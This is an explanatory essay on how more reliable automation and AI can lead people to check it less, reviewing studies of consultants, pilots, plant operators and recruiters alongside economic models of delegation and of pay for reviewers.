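The best-known evidence on uneven ability comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues of 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants doing realistic work. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and then in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

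One set of tasks involved developing and marketing a new product, which GPT-4 could do well. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), which summarizes the published results, reports that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% better. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on a first assessment improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

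The other task was a case about brand strategy, in which consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures but missed an important point in the interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting, 60% did. The average drop across the two AI groups was about 19 percentage points. The introduction seems to have made matters worse, perhaps by making consultants more confident in GPT-4's answers, though the summary gives no reason.

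Harvard Business School attributes the drop to consultants trusting a plausible analysis and following it to the wrong conclusion. This is close to the student's mistake with calculus, since consultants had no obvious sign that GPT-4 would fail at the case. It is hard to blame the result on carelessness alone, because the consultants were experienced, had incentives to do well, and were working on tasks much like their daily work.

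But the experiment compared having GPT-4 with having no AI, not two versions of a system, so it can't show that an improvement made anyone worse off. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also designed the tasks, so the results don't show how often consultants meet a case like the one about brand strategy. If only one task in fifty is like that, access to GPT-4 could still be well worth having. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well solve the case.

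The drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the consultants were worse off, since some may have knowingly accepted a less reliable answer to save effort. To distinguish that choice from a mistaken belief, the study would have had to measure how likely the consultants thought GPT-4 was to be right and how much they valued the saved effort. Testing whether upgrades cause over-delegation would also require giving some consultants an older model and others a newer one, and letting both groups decide which tasks to hand over.

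## Reduced monitoring of more reliable automation

The consultants could check GPT-4's analysis before relying on it, and people who delegate can often do the same. People tend to check a system less as it becomes more reliable, so although it fails less often, they catch a smaller share of its failures. This can undo some or all of the improvement. Researchers call this problem complacency, and they were studying it in pilots and plant operators decades before chatbots existed.

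Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as sub-optimal monitoring of automation. A person who checks less than before is therefore complacent only if they now check less than the system's actual failure rate warrants.

Suppose an agent pays a household's bills. Trust is the household's belief that the agent will pay them correctly. Complacency is never opening the bank statement when mistakes are common enough to make checking worthwhile. Automation bias is following a wrong recommendation from the agent, such as approving a second payment of the same bill. Loss of skill is being unable to work out which bills are due when the agent is unavailable.

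These problems often occur together but need different remedies. A monthly reminder to read the statement might correct complacency, but it won't help someone who no longer understands the statement. Trust and complacency can also occur separately. A person can trust the agent and still check it because a mistake would be expensive, or distrust it and be too busy to check.

### What automation leaves people to do

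Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the others to people. In a chemical plant or a cockpit, this mostly means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs, and people do both badly if they no longer do the automated tasks themselves.

Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

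Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched the plant for years may no longer be skilled at running it. Operators who run a process by hand also know what state it is in, and some arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must suddenly take over from a computer has no such preparation and usually faces abnormal conditions.

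Asking the operator to check the computer is also odd, because the company installed it to make better decisions than the operator does. If the computer weighs more factors more quickly than a person can, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Someone reviewing a long program written by an AI agent is in a similar position.

More checking can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators did worse with computer assistance because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because people so rarely have to intervene. But her paper is an argument about system design and doesn't measure how monitoring changes as reliability rises.

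### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people in a simple flight simulator. Participants tracked a target with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while automation monitored gauges for malfunctions. Participants also had to catch any malfunction the automation missed.

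*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with the same design and 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions across four gauges. In the constant condition, the automation caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) in every block for half the participants and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. When the automation missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the displaced pointer and press a key.

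Participants using automation with variable reliability were catching more than 80% of its failures after the first four blocks. Those using automation with constant reliability did not do significantly worse in the first block, but they caught significantly fewer failures in every later block, and the gap grew over time. The 1993 paper reports that the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes.

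Whether the automation's reliability stayed constant affected detection, but detection did not differ significantly between participants whose automation always caught 87.5% of malfunctions and those whose automation always caught 56.25%. With so few participants in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constancy from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that repetition strengthens this view. People have less chance to form a fixed view of automation that keeps changing.

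For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automation to simulate a total breakdown. Participants who were used to automation with constant reliability began to catch more malfunctions, but they never caught as many as the others.

In the experiment where watching the gauges was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected automation failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The monitoring failures in the main experiment therefore came from how people divided their attention between tasks.

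These results do not seem to count against more reliable automation. If people catch the same share of failures at both constant reliability levels, say 40%, they miss 1.2 failures per block when the automation fails twice and 4.2 when it fails seven times.

The comparison with variable reliability is more worrying. The alternating automation fails 4.5 times per block on average, so a participant who catches 80% of these failures misses 0.9. Now suppose an upgrade makes the automation catch 87.5% of malfunctions in every block, which leaves the good blocks unchanged and improves the bad ones. If the participant then catches only 40% of the failures, they miss 1.2 per block. They miss more failures than before the upgrade whenever their detection rate falls below 55%. The 40% is invented and nobody in the experiment received such an upgrade, but the example illustrates how better automation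 could produce a worse result simply by being more consistent.

### When failures become rare

Automation that fails twice in ten minutes is far less reliable than any an airline would use. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies that included more realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching displays for failures. As reliability rose, they trusted the system more and monitored it less well.

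This differs from the earlier finding that the level of reliability made no difference. One possible explanation is that people treat all systems that fail every few minutes much the same, and relax only when failures become rare.

Bailey and Scerbo also found that, over three sessions, people got worse at spotting a single automation failure as they got to know the system. People who use a system that almost never fails get few reminders that it can. Performance was worst on the displays that took the most thought to monitor. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, also reports that people who expressed more trust and confidence in automation, and used it more often, were poorer monitors overall.

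Still, a lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that more failures get through. Suppose an upgrade reduces a system's failures from 10 to 2 in every 100 tasks, and two users who used to check it carefully now catch only 30% of the failures.

| User | Undetected before the upgrade | Undetected after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Caught 80% of failures before | 2 of 10 | 1.4 of 2 |
| Caught 90% of failures before | 1 of 10 | 1.4 of 2 |

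The upgrade helps the first user and hurts the second. Failures have become five times rarer, so undetected failures increase only if the share that a user misses grows more than fivefold. The first user missed 20%, so even if they never checked again, they would miss 2 failures, as many as before. The second user misses more than before once their detection rate falls below 50%. The more careful a user was, the smaller the drop in detection that makes them miss more failures than before. For a user who used to catch 99%, the threshold is 95%.

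If the second user still caught 90% of failures after the upgrade, they would miss only 0.2 per 100 tasks. The other 1.2 missed failures result from their lower detection rate. Whether that makes them worse off depends on how much damage a missed failure does and how much they value the time saved by checking less.

The detection rate can also fall without users becoming less careful. If 8 of the original 10 failures were obvious and the other 2 almost impossible to spot, a user who caught only the obvious ones had a detection rate of 80%. An upgrade that removes those 8 lowers the rate to zero, even though the user misses the same 2 failures as before. This is unlikely to explain the drop in the simulator, where every failure was a displaced pointer, but it could matter a great deal for AI systems if developers fix the most visible mistakes first.

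### How much monitoring is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were calling people complacent without working out how much monitoring would have been optimal. Someone with several tasks can't watch them all at once, and it makes sense to check the ones that rarely go wrong less often. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss a failure that happens while they are looking elsewhere. On this view, people are complacent only if they monitor less often than is optimal. A passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, adds that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

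A simple calculation shows what an optimal rate looks like. Suppose an automatic system waters a greenhouse. Every day that a fault goes unnoticed destroys plants worth 20, and each check takes attention worth 1. Faults begin on one day in ten. If the owner checks every T days, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, so the average daily loss is

1/T + 0.1 · 20 · T/2 = 1/T + T

The loss is lowest, at 2, when the owner checks every day. An upgrade then makes faults five times rarer, and the loss becomes 1/T + 0.2T, ignoring the small chance of a second fault before the next check.

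| Time between checks | Daily loss before the upgrade | Daily loss after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 2.2 days | 2.65 | 0.89 |
| 5 days | 5.20 | 1.20 |
| 10 days | 10.10 | 2.10 |

After the upgrade, the best interval between checks rises from one day to about 2.2 days, so a correctly informed owner checks less than half as often and benefits. An owner who keeps checking daily wastes attention and does exactly as badly as one who checks every five days.

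The owner who checks every five days is complacent but still much better off than before the upgrade. Only an owner who waits more than about nine and a half days between checks, over four times the best interval, ends up worse off than with the old system. Evidence of complacency alone therefore does not show that the improvement hurt anyone.

The flight-simulator experiments only partly pass Moray and Inagaki's test. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, so those who seldom looked at the gauges were partly following instructions. But participants whose automation varied in reliability had the same instructions and caught many more failures, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they did the other tasks. This suggests that participants whose automation had constant reliability could have monitored it better without doing much worse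 on the other tasks.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests for complacency by comparing data from earlier experiments with the best way to divide attention, which it finds by scoring each option in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others but became more efficient over time. The article argues that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency, which should make monitoring worse as people relax.

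That conclusion depends partly on what complacency means. Merritt and colleagues' definition requires only that monitoring be sub-optimal, so people can improve and still fall short of optimal. But inefficient monitoring could also mean looking at the wrong moments rather than too seldom.

Bailey and Scerbo's main result doesn't pass the test by itself, because someone who monitored optimally would also watch a more reliable system less and miss more of its failures. The decline with experience is more suggestive, but participants may have started out too watchful and gradually learned how rare failures were.

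These results also don't require a person to be smug or lazy. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a neural network model of human performance that reproduces the basic complacency effect and the difference between constant and variable reliability. The model also accounts for the effects of harder tasks and of handing control back to the person from time to time.

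An Aerossurance article discusses the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones's proposal that, instead of labelling people "complacent", we ask whether they failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. In a near miss on a British railway in 2015, for example, track workers walked back along an open line after lunch because they had done so safely that morning. One safe walk was very little evidence about the danger, so they seem more likely to have misjudged the risk than to have accepted it. Similarly, users of an AI system misperceive a risk if they misjudge it, but not if they see it and accept it.

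### When automation does more of the job

Automation can also improve by taking on more of a task, rather than doing the same part more reliably. It might gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that varied how much of a task was automated. For each outcome, it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the outcome always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls.

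| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped while it was working but hurt when it stopped working. The results for workload and awareness were less consistent, and two experiments even found that more automation strongly increased reported workload.

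The pattern was strongest in the six experiments where extra automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, as when an assistant picks a flight instead of just comparing flights. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. However, only two of the six had data on breakdowns, so the −0.90 figure is much less certain than it looks.

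These correlations also show only the direction of the effects, not their size, so they can't be used to determine whether the gains on ordinary days outweigh the losses on bad ones. Most of the experiments used student participants, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experimental results can predict performance in any reasonably complex workplace.

The breakdown measure covers cases where the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task themselves. It tests whether people can take over, whereas the gauge experiments tested whether they notice a failure at all. A user whose AI agent makes a mistake with no obvious sign has to notice it before they can take over.

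### Better checkers and AI agents

Automation increasingly checks work as well as doing it. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model an organisation that uses both an automated checker and human reviewers, such as a company reviewing changes to its software. Reviewers need practice to keep their skills. When the checker improves, an extra unit of human skill prevents fewer errors, so the organisation pays for less practice.

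In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the least informative checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works, and the one with the most informative checker detects 99.3%. When the checkers first fail, detection falls to 75.0% in the first organisation and to 21.5% in the second, which has stopped routine practice altogether.

The better checker can still be the better choice. Per 100 errors, it prevents 12.5 more while it works and lets 53.5 more through when it is unavailable. If errors are equally common at all times, it would have to be unavailable about 19% of the time before it let more through overall. That figure assumes people never recover their skills during an interruption. In the model they do, and the 53.5-point gap narrows to 6 points within ten periods. But a good average is little help to an organisation that must catch errors *during* an interruption,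 such as a hospital or a power company.

In this model, the organisation foresees that its reviewers will lose skill and decides that maintaining it isn't worth the expense, so the loss doesn't depend on anyone being complacent. It can still harm customers who know nothing about it.

Gan and Gan cite a 2025 observational study of colonoscopy as the closest real evidence. After several centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, doctors working without the AI found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. Because these examinations didn't use AI, the drop wasn't caused by reduced monitoring of a system in use. It could reflect lost skill, less effort or a change in which patients had examinations without AI.

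Automation bias is a separate weakness in decision support. Gan and Gan summarise research showing that even experts follow an imperfect aid's wrong advice and miss problems it fails to flag, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented this. Some of it resembles complacency, because a person who relies on an aid to flag problems may stop looking for others. But checking more often wouldn't help a person who reads a wrong recommendation closely and still accepts it.

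Partly automated cars are a familiar case of people supervising automation, but Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on them as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on. Some found that the automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of ordinary driving.

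AI agents are harder to supervise than the simulator's gauges. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that agents act by themselves over many steps, their workings are opaque, and their performance can change over time. To intervene, a person must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. Otherwise, an organisation can make someone responsible for preventing harm when they have no power to do so.

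In the simulator, every failure looked the same, and a glance was enough to find it. An AI agent's mistake may occur early in a long series of steps and look like a reasonable decision, so the user may never notice it. Each check therefore takes longer, and users have less evidence of how often the agent fails.

It also makes sense to check less often when each check takes longer. In the greenhouse example, if a check took attention worth 5 instead of 1, the best interval after the upgrade would be 5 days instead of 2.2. Users who rarely read through everything an agent has done may therefore be behaving sensibly, even though they miss more mistakes.

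How much a missed failure matters depends on what the agent can do. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, recommends stronger failure detection when an agent's actions have high stakes, when they can't be reversed, and when the agent has wide access to tools or memory. Users may give a more reliable agent more access, so their losses can grow even as missed failures become rarer. Suppose a missed failure loses the user 10 when the agent can only prepare payments and 100 when it can make them. If the agent still only prepares payments after the upgrade, the user whose undetected failures fell from 2 to 1.4 per 100 tasks loses 14 per 100 tasks instead of 20. If the upgrade also leads them to let the agent make payments, they lose 140.

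## When less checking is a sensible saving and when it is a mistake

Checking an AI system less is a sensible saving if the effort saved matters more to the person than the extra errors that get through, and a mistake if it doesn't. A practical test is whether the person would still check as little if they knew how often the system fails and how many of its failures they would catch.

### Checking only the unclear cases

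*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, shows that a correctly informed worker can make more mistakes when their AI system improves. In the model, a recruiter decides whether each job candidate is good enough to interview. An AI system scores each candidate, and the recruiter infers from the score how likely the candidate is to be good. The recruiter can then follow the score or make an effort that always reveals the right answer. A correct decision adds 1 to the recruiter's payoff, and making the effort reduces it by C.

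A recruiter who follows a score showing a 90% chance that a candidate is good will be wrong 10% of the time. Examining the candidate removes that risk, so it is worth doing only if the risk is greater than C. A more accurate AI produces fewer unclear scores, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates.

The table shows the model's results for C = 0.2 when half of all candidates are good. The payoff is the recruiter's average per candidate, after subtracting effort.

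| AI's own accuracy | Candidates the recruiter examines | Accuracy of the final decision | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

When the AI improves from 65% to 75%, the recruiter makes about 2.6 more mistakes per 100 candidates but examines 30 fewer, which saves effort worth 6. The recruiter is better off overall, but an employer who loses a lot from each bad decision could easily be worse off, even though nobody has misjudged anything.

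Accuracy starts at 100% only because effort in the model always leads to the right decision. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort could fail, the same tension would remain, but the curve would be J-shaped, so people with a very good AI would make better decisions than people working alone.

The next table gives the model's results when the recruiter misjudges the AI. The AI's real accuracy stays at 87.5%, and only the recruiter's belief about it changes.

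| Recruiter believes the AI's accuracy is | Candidates examined | Accuracy of the final decision | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 99.2% | 0.891 |
| 87.5% (correct) | 26% | 96.3% | 0.911 |
| 97% | 13% | 92.9% | 0.903 |

The recruiter who distrusts the AI makes the fewest mistakes but has the lowest payoff. Dell'Acqua proves that, in this model, underestimating the AI never makes decisions less accurate. An employer may welcome that, but the recruiter is wasting effort. The recruiter who overestimates the AI is also making an error, since they would examine twice as many candidates if they judged it correctly. They still get a much higher payoff than a correctly informed recruiter with the 75% AI, who gets 0.84.

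### The recruiters' experiment

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each to assess 44 applications for a software job. They judged only whether each applicant was good enough at maths. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each question had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

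Each recruiter was randomly assigned either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI were told in the instructions how accurate it was. Recruiters practised on 12 applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted. The main results leave out 19 people who failed an attention check.

The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

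| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper's title is slightly misleading, because recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The weaker AI seems to have made people work harder than they would have alone. The other measure of effort, how often recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly.

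The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Without weighting for confidence, the weaker AI's advantage is one percentage point, and a gap that large would arise by chance about half the time. The confidence-weighted score gives more credit for confident right answers and takes more away for confident wrong ones. On that score, the advantage is only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy).

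Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes that people should not be doing simple prediction tasks like the recruiters' at all. The recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate could have matched that rate by accepting every recommendation, but they intervened and were right 74% of the time.

On average, recruiters rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations from the 85% AI. For their final accuracy to be 74.4%, about 8 of those rejections must have corrected a mistake and about 18 must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Recruiters with the perfect AI wrongly rejected about 15% of its recommendations, although the instructions said that it was right more than 99% of the time.

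By their own standards, then, these recruiters checked too much, since following the 85% AI would have earned them larger bonuses for less work. Those with the weaker AI spent ten seconds more per application than people working alone, and were almost exactly as accurate as the AI alone. Some may have enjoyed using their judgement, or felt that the client was paying for it, which would make the extra work less wasteful. Even so, the experiment can't support the claim that a better AI leads people to delegate more than is good for them.

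The model and the experiment lead to different conclusions because, in the model, effort always reveals the truth. In the experiment, recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. It makes sense for them to reject advice from an AI that is right 85% of the time only if they can tell which of its recommendations are wrong.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results on time. The instructions for the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the stated percentage. They described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some" mistakes. The experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's quality from the effect of these words. If the words matter most, a more guarded description of the better AI might have kept people as alert as they were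 with the weaker one.

Recruiters with the high-quality (85%) AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with no AI. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage Collins quotes, overstates the result by saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people respond too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overrate the precision of their own information, and less because they underrate the AI. A person can therefore know how good a system is and still delegate badly, because they misjudge how well they would do without it. This explanation fits the recruiters well. The more experienced ones seem to have overrated their own judgment, as the perfect AI raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for the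 less experienced.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction is confident, as the recruiter in the model does. The best policy they identified was to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the AI's prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

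### When the employer loses and the worker doesn't

Two people can cut back on their own work in the same way, one sensibly and the other by mistake, as the model by Huang and colleagues shows. As before, the worker succeeds 75% of the time, values the effort of a task at 1 and has no useful way of checking the AI's output. The table shows gains and losses relative to having no AI.

| AI succeeds | Worker believes it succeeds | Worker's choice | Worker | Institution |
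|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | keeps the task | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | delegates | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| 65% | 70% | delegates | −0.4 | −2.3 |

An upgrade from 65% to 70% leads a correctly informed worker to delegate. The worker gives up 0.7 in expected success to save effort worth 1, and the institution loses 1.0. The worker in the last row also delegates, but because of an overestimate, and loses 0.4. A manager who saw only that both had stopped doing the task could not tell which had made a mistake.

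Most workers can check an AI's output to some extent, and Huang and colleagues show that small differences in this ability can produce large differences in behaviour. In their model, a worker who delegates chooses how much effort to put into looking for mistakes. With more effort the worker finds more mistakes, with diminishing returns, and redoes the task after finding one.

With the 65% AI and the same value of effort, a worker who would catch just under 35% of its mistakes does the whole task by hand. A worker who would catch just over 35% delegates the whole task and puts effort worth about 0.75 into checking. The two workers are almost equally well off, but delegation lowers the success rate from 75% to about 74%, and the institution loses about 0.2. The institution gains from delegation only if the worker catches more than about 38% of the AI's mistakes. Training someone to check slightly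 better can therefore hurt the institution at first, because it can make delegation worthwhile for the worker before their checking is good enough for the institution to benefit.

The jump is larger among people who can't check at all. A person who values the effort of the task at 1.39 keeps it, while one who values it at 1.41 delegates it. Delegating lowers the success rate by ten percentage points and loses the institution about 2.2. An institution that sees such a drop might suspect that professional standards have suddenly collapsed, even though the worker's preferences have barely changed.

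These jumps happen because the benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. Huang and colleagues also consider workers who find each further bit of delegation harder than the last. These workers delegate part of the work and the change becomes gradual, but the institution can still lose.

### Paying people to stay alert

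An employer can try to encourage checking by paying for accuracy, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this the "human-AI contracting paradox" in a 2025 paper. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains their reasoning. If the AI is nearly always right, someone who approves its output without reading it is nearly always right too. To make reading worthwhile, the employer has to pay a lot for the rare occasions when reading makes a difference.

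A formula from Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, gives a sense of the amounts. Suppose a reviewer who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the AI's mistakes, and the effort is equivalent to losing e²/2. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the employer pays R for each correct result, the reviewer gains Rp for each extra unit of effort and gives up e. They therefore choose e = Rp. For the reviewer to catch half of the mistakes, R must equal 0.5/p:

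| AI's error rate | Payment needed per correct result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

The effort is worth only 0.125 in every row, so the employer pays the reviewer almost entirely for results that the AI would have got right anyway. At an error rate of 1%, the employer pays about 50 per task to prevent one error in every 200 tasks, which makes sense only if an error does at least about 10,000 in damage.

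Yin and colleagues prove that if reviewers are risk-neutral and their pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Under any other scheme in which pay depends only on accuracy and never falls when more results are correct, the payment still grows without limit as errors disappear, although the proof guarantees only much slower growth.

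Both results assume that pay can't be negative. At an error rate of 1%, fining the reviewer 50 for each error would create the same incentive as paying 50 for each success. The reviewer would expect to pay fines of only 0.25 per task, which a small rise in basic pay could cover. So part of the problem is that few people would accept a job with fines hundreds of times larger than the effort of a task.

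Some employers will decide that vigilance isn't worth the money. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they may delay adopting advanced AI, rely on it completely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) reached a similar conclusion with an earlier model, in which an organisation that needs a person to put effort into learning about its options may invest less in making its AI reliable.

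The workers generally gain from this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025), better AI raises the chance that an investment succeeds even if the finance worker slacks. The employer then has to pay more to make hard work attractive, and the worker keeps the difference. In these models, weak vigilance is a problem for whoever pays for the checking, and it can occur even when no one overestimates the AI.

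Employers may do better by paying directly for checking. Yin and colleagues propose secretly giving reviewers a wrong answer in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for catching it. In the example above, planting a mistake in 5% of tasks and paying 10 for each one caught would lead reviewers to catch half of all mistakes. The bonuses would average 0.25 per task, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The employer would also have to prepare the planted mistakes.

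This works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted mistakes without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors that the AI made and people later corrected. They tested their method on real survey and protein data, but with simulated reviewers whose behaviour followed the model's assumptions, so it is unclear how real people would react to an employer who deliberately misleads them.

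*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested incentives on people in an experiment and traced much of their over-reliance on AI to a lack of reward for checking its recommendations. Bonuses that varied from case to case improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also increased mental load, so people completed fewer tasks. The bonuses sometimes led people to rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better, so they can lead people to waste effort on checking when it would be sensible to check less.

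Someone who uses an AI agent for their own affairs doesn't have this problem in the same form. If the agent pays the wrong bill, the user loses the money, so they care about mistakes without being paid to. They may still check rarely, for the same reason as the correctly informed greenhouse owner in the previous section, but they have already taken the possible damage into account.

### When workers lose by their own measure

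In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), the person who loses is a worker with a fixed number of hours and an unlimited supply of projects. Each project takes a setup time t₀, after which the AI attempts it and the worker spends a time t reviewing and correcting the result. The worker wants to complete as many successful projects as possible, so less review helps only if it leads to more successes overall.

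The AI succeeds alone with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the scale of the AI and α measures how much scale helps with this kind of work. With review, a project succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs−t). The number of successes per hour is therefore

(1 − e^(−αs−t)) / (t + t₀)

The best review time t solves t + t₀ + 1 = e^(αs+t), or is zero once αs reaches ln(1 + t₀). The worker knows which version of the AI they have, but may be wrong about α. Suppose the setup time t₀ is one hour and the worker thinks α is twice its real value. When αs is 0.347, the AI succeeds alone 29% of the time, but the worker believes it succeeds 50% of the time. The table shows what 100 hours of work would produce.

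| | Review time per project | Projects | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.15 hours | 46.6 | 68.2% | 31.8 |
| AI, correct belief | 0.61 hours | 61.9 | 61.8% | 38.2 |
| AI, overestimated | none | 100 | 29.3% | 29.3 |

A worker with correct beliefs cuts review from 1.15 hours to 0.61, which is a sensible saving. The success rate drops by more than six percentage points, but output rises from 0.318 successful projects per hour without AI to 0.382. Cutting the remaining 0.61 hours is a mistake, because output then falls to 0.293 per hour, lower than without AI. The employer loses, and the worker is also worse off by the measure they were trying to maximise.

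The harm depends on how capable the AI is. The next table shows successes per hour as the AI improves, for workers who estimate α correctly, at twice its true value, or at half its true value.

| αs | AI succeeds alone | Correct belief | Doubles α | Halves α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.351 | 0.338 | 0.349 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.372 | 0.323 | 0.367 |
| 0.347 | 29% | 0.382 | 0.293 | 0.376 |
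| 0.5 | 39% | 0.424 | 0.393 | 0.406 |
| 0.693 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.452 |

The worker who doubles α gains from the first improvements and then loses, because their review time falls faster than the AI's mistakes do. Output recovers after αs = 0.347 because they have stopped reviewing altogether and have no review left to cut, so each further improvement makes more projects succeed. The donor who was already over-delegating gained from further improvements for the same reason. Once the AI succeeds half the time, even a correctly informed worker stops reviewing, so the overestimate does no harm.

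The worker who halves α reviews too much at every stage. They still review less as the AI improves, and cutting some of the excess helps them, so their output never falls, though it rises more slowly. By the last row they do worse than the worker who overestimates the AI, so underestimating it is not always the safer mistake.

This worker ends up with less than they would have without AI only if their overestimate is quite large. They stop reviewing when they believe the AI succeeds half the time, and at that point they fall below the no-AI level only if it really succeeds less than about 32% of the time. A smaller error can still leave them worse off after an upgrade than before it. If they think α is one and a half times its real value, output peaks and then falls slightly before they stop reviewing.

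Two features of the model make giving up review look better than it often is. A failed project wastes only the time the worker spent on it, and the worker can always start another. In practice, someone whose work for clients fails half the time will probably lose those clients. If failure carried a penalty, a correctly informed worker would keep reviewing the AI's work at higher levels of capability, and overestimating the AI could do damage for longer.

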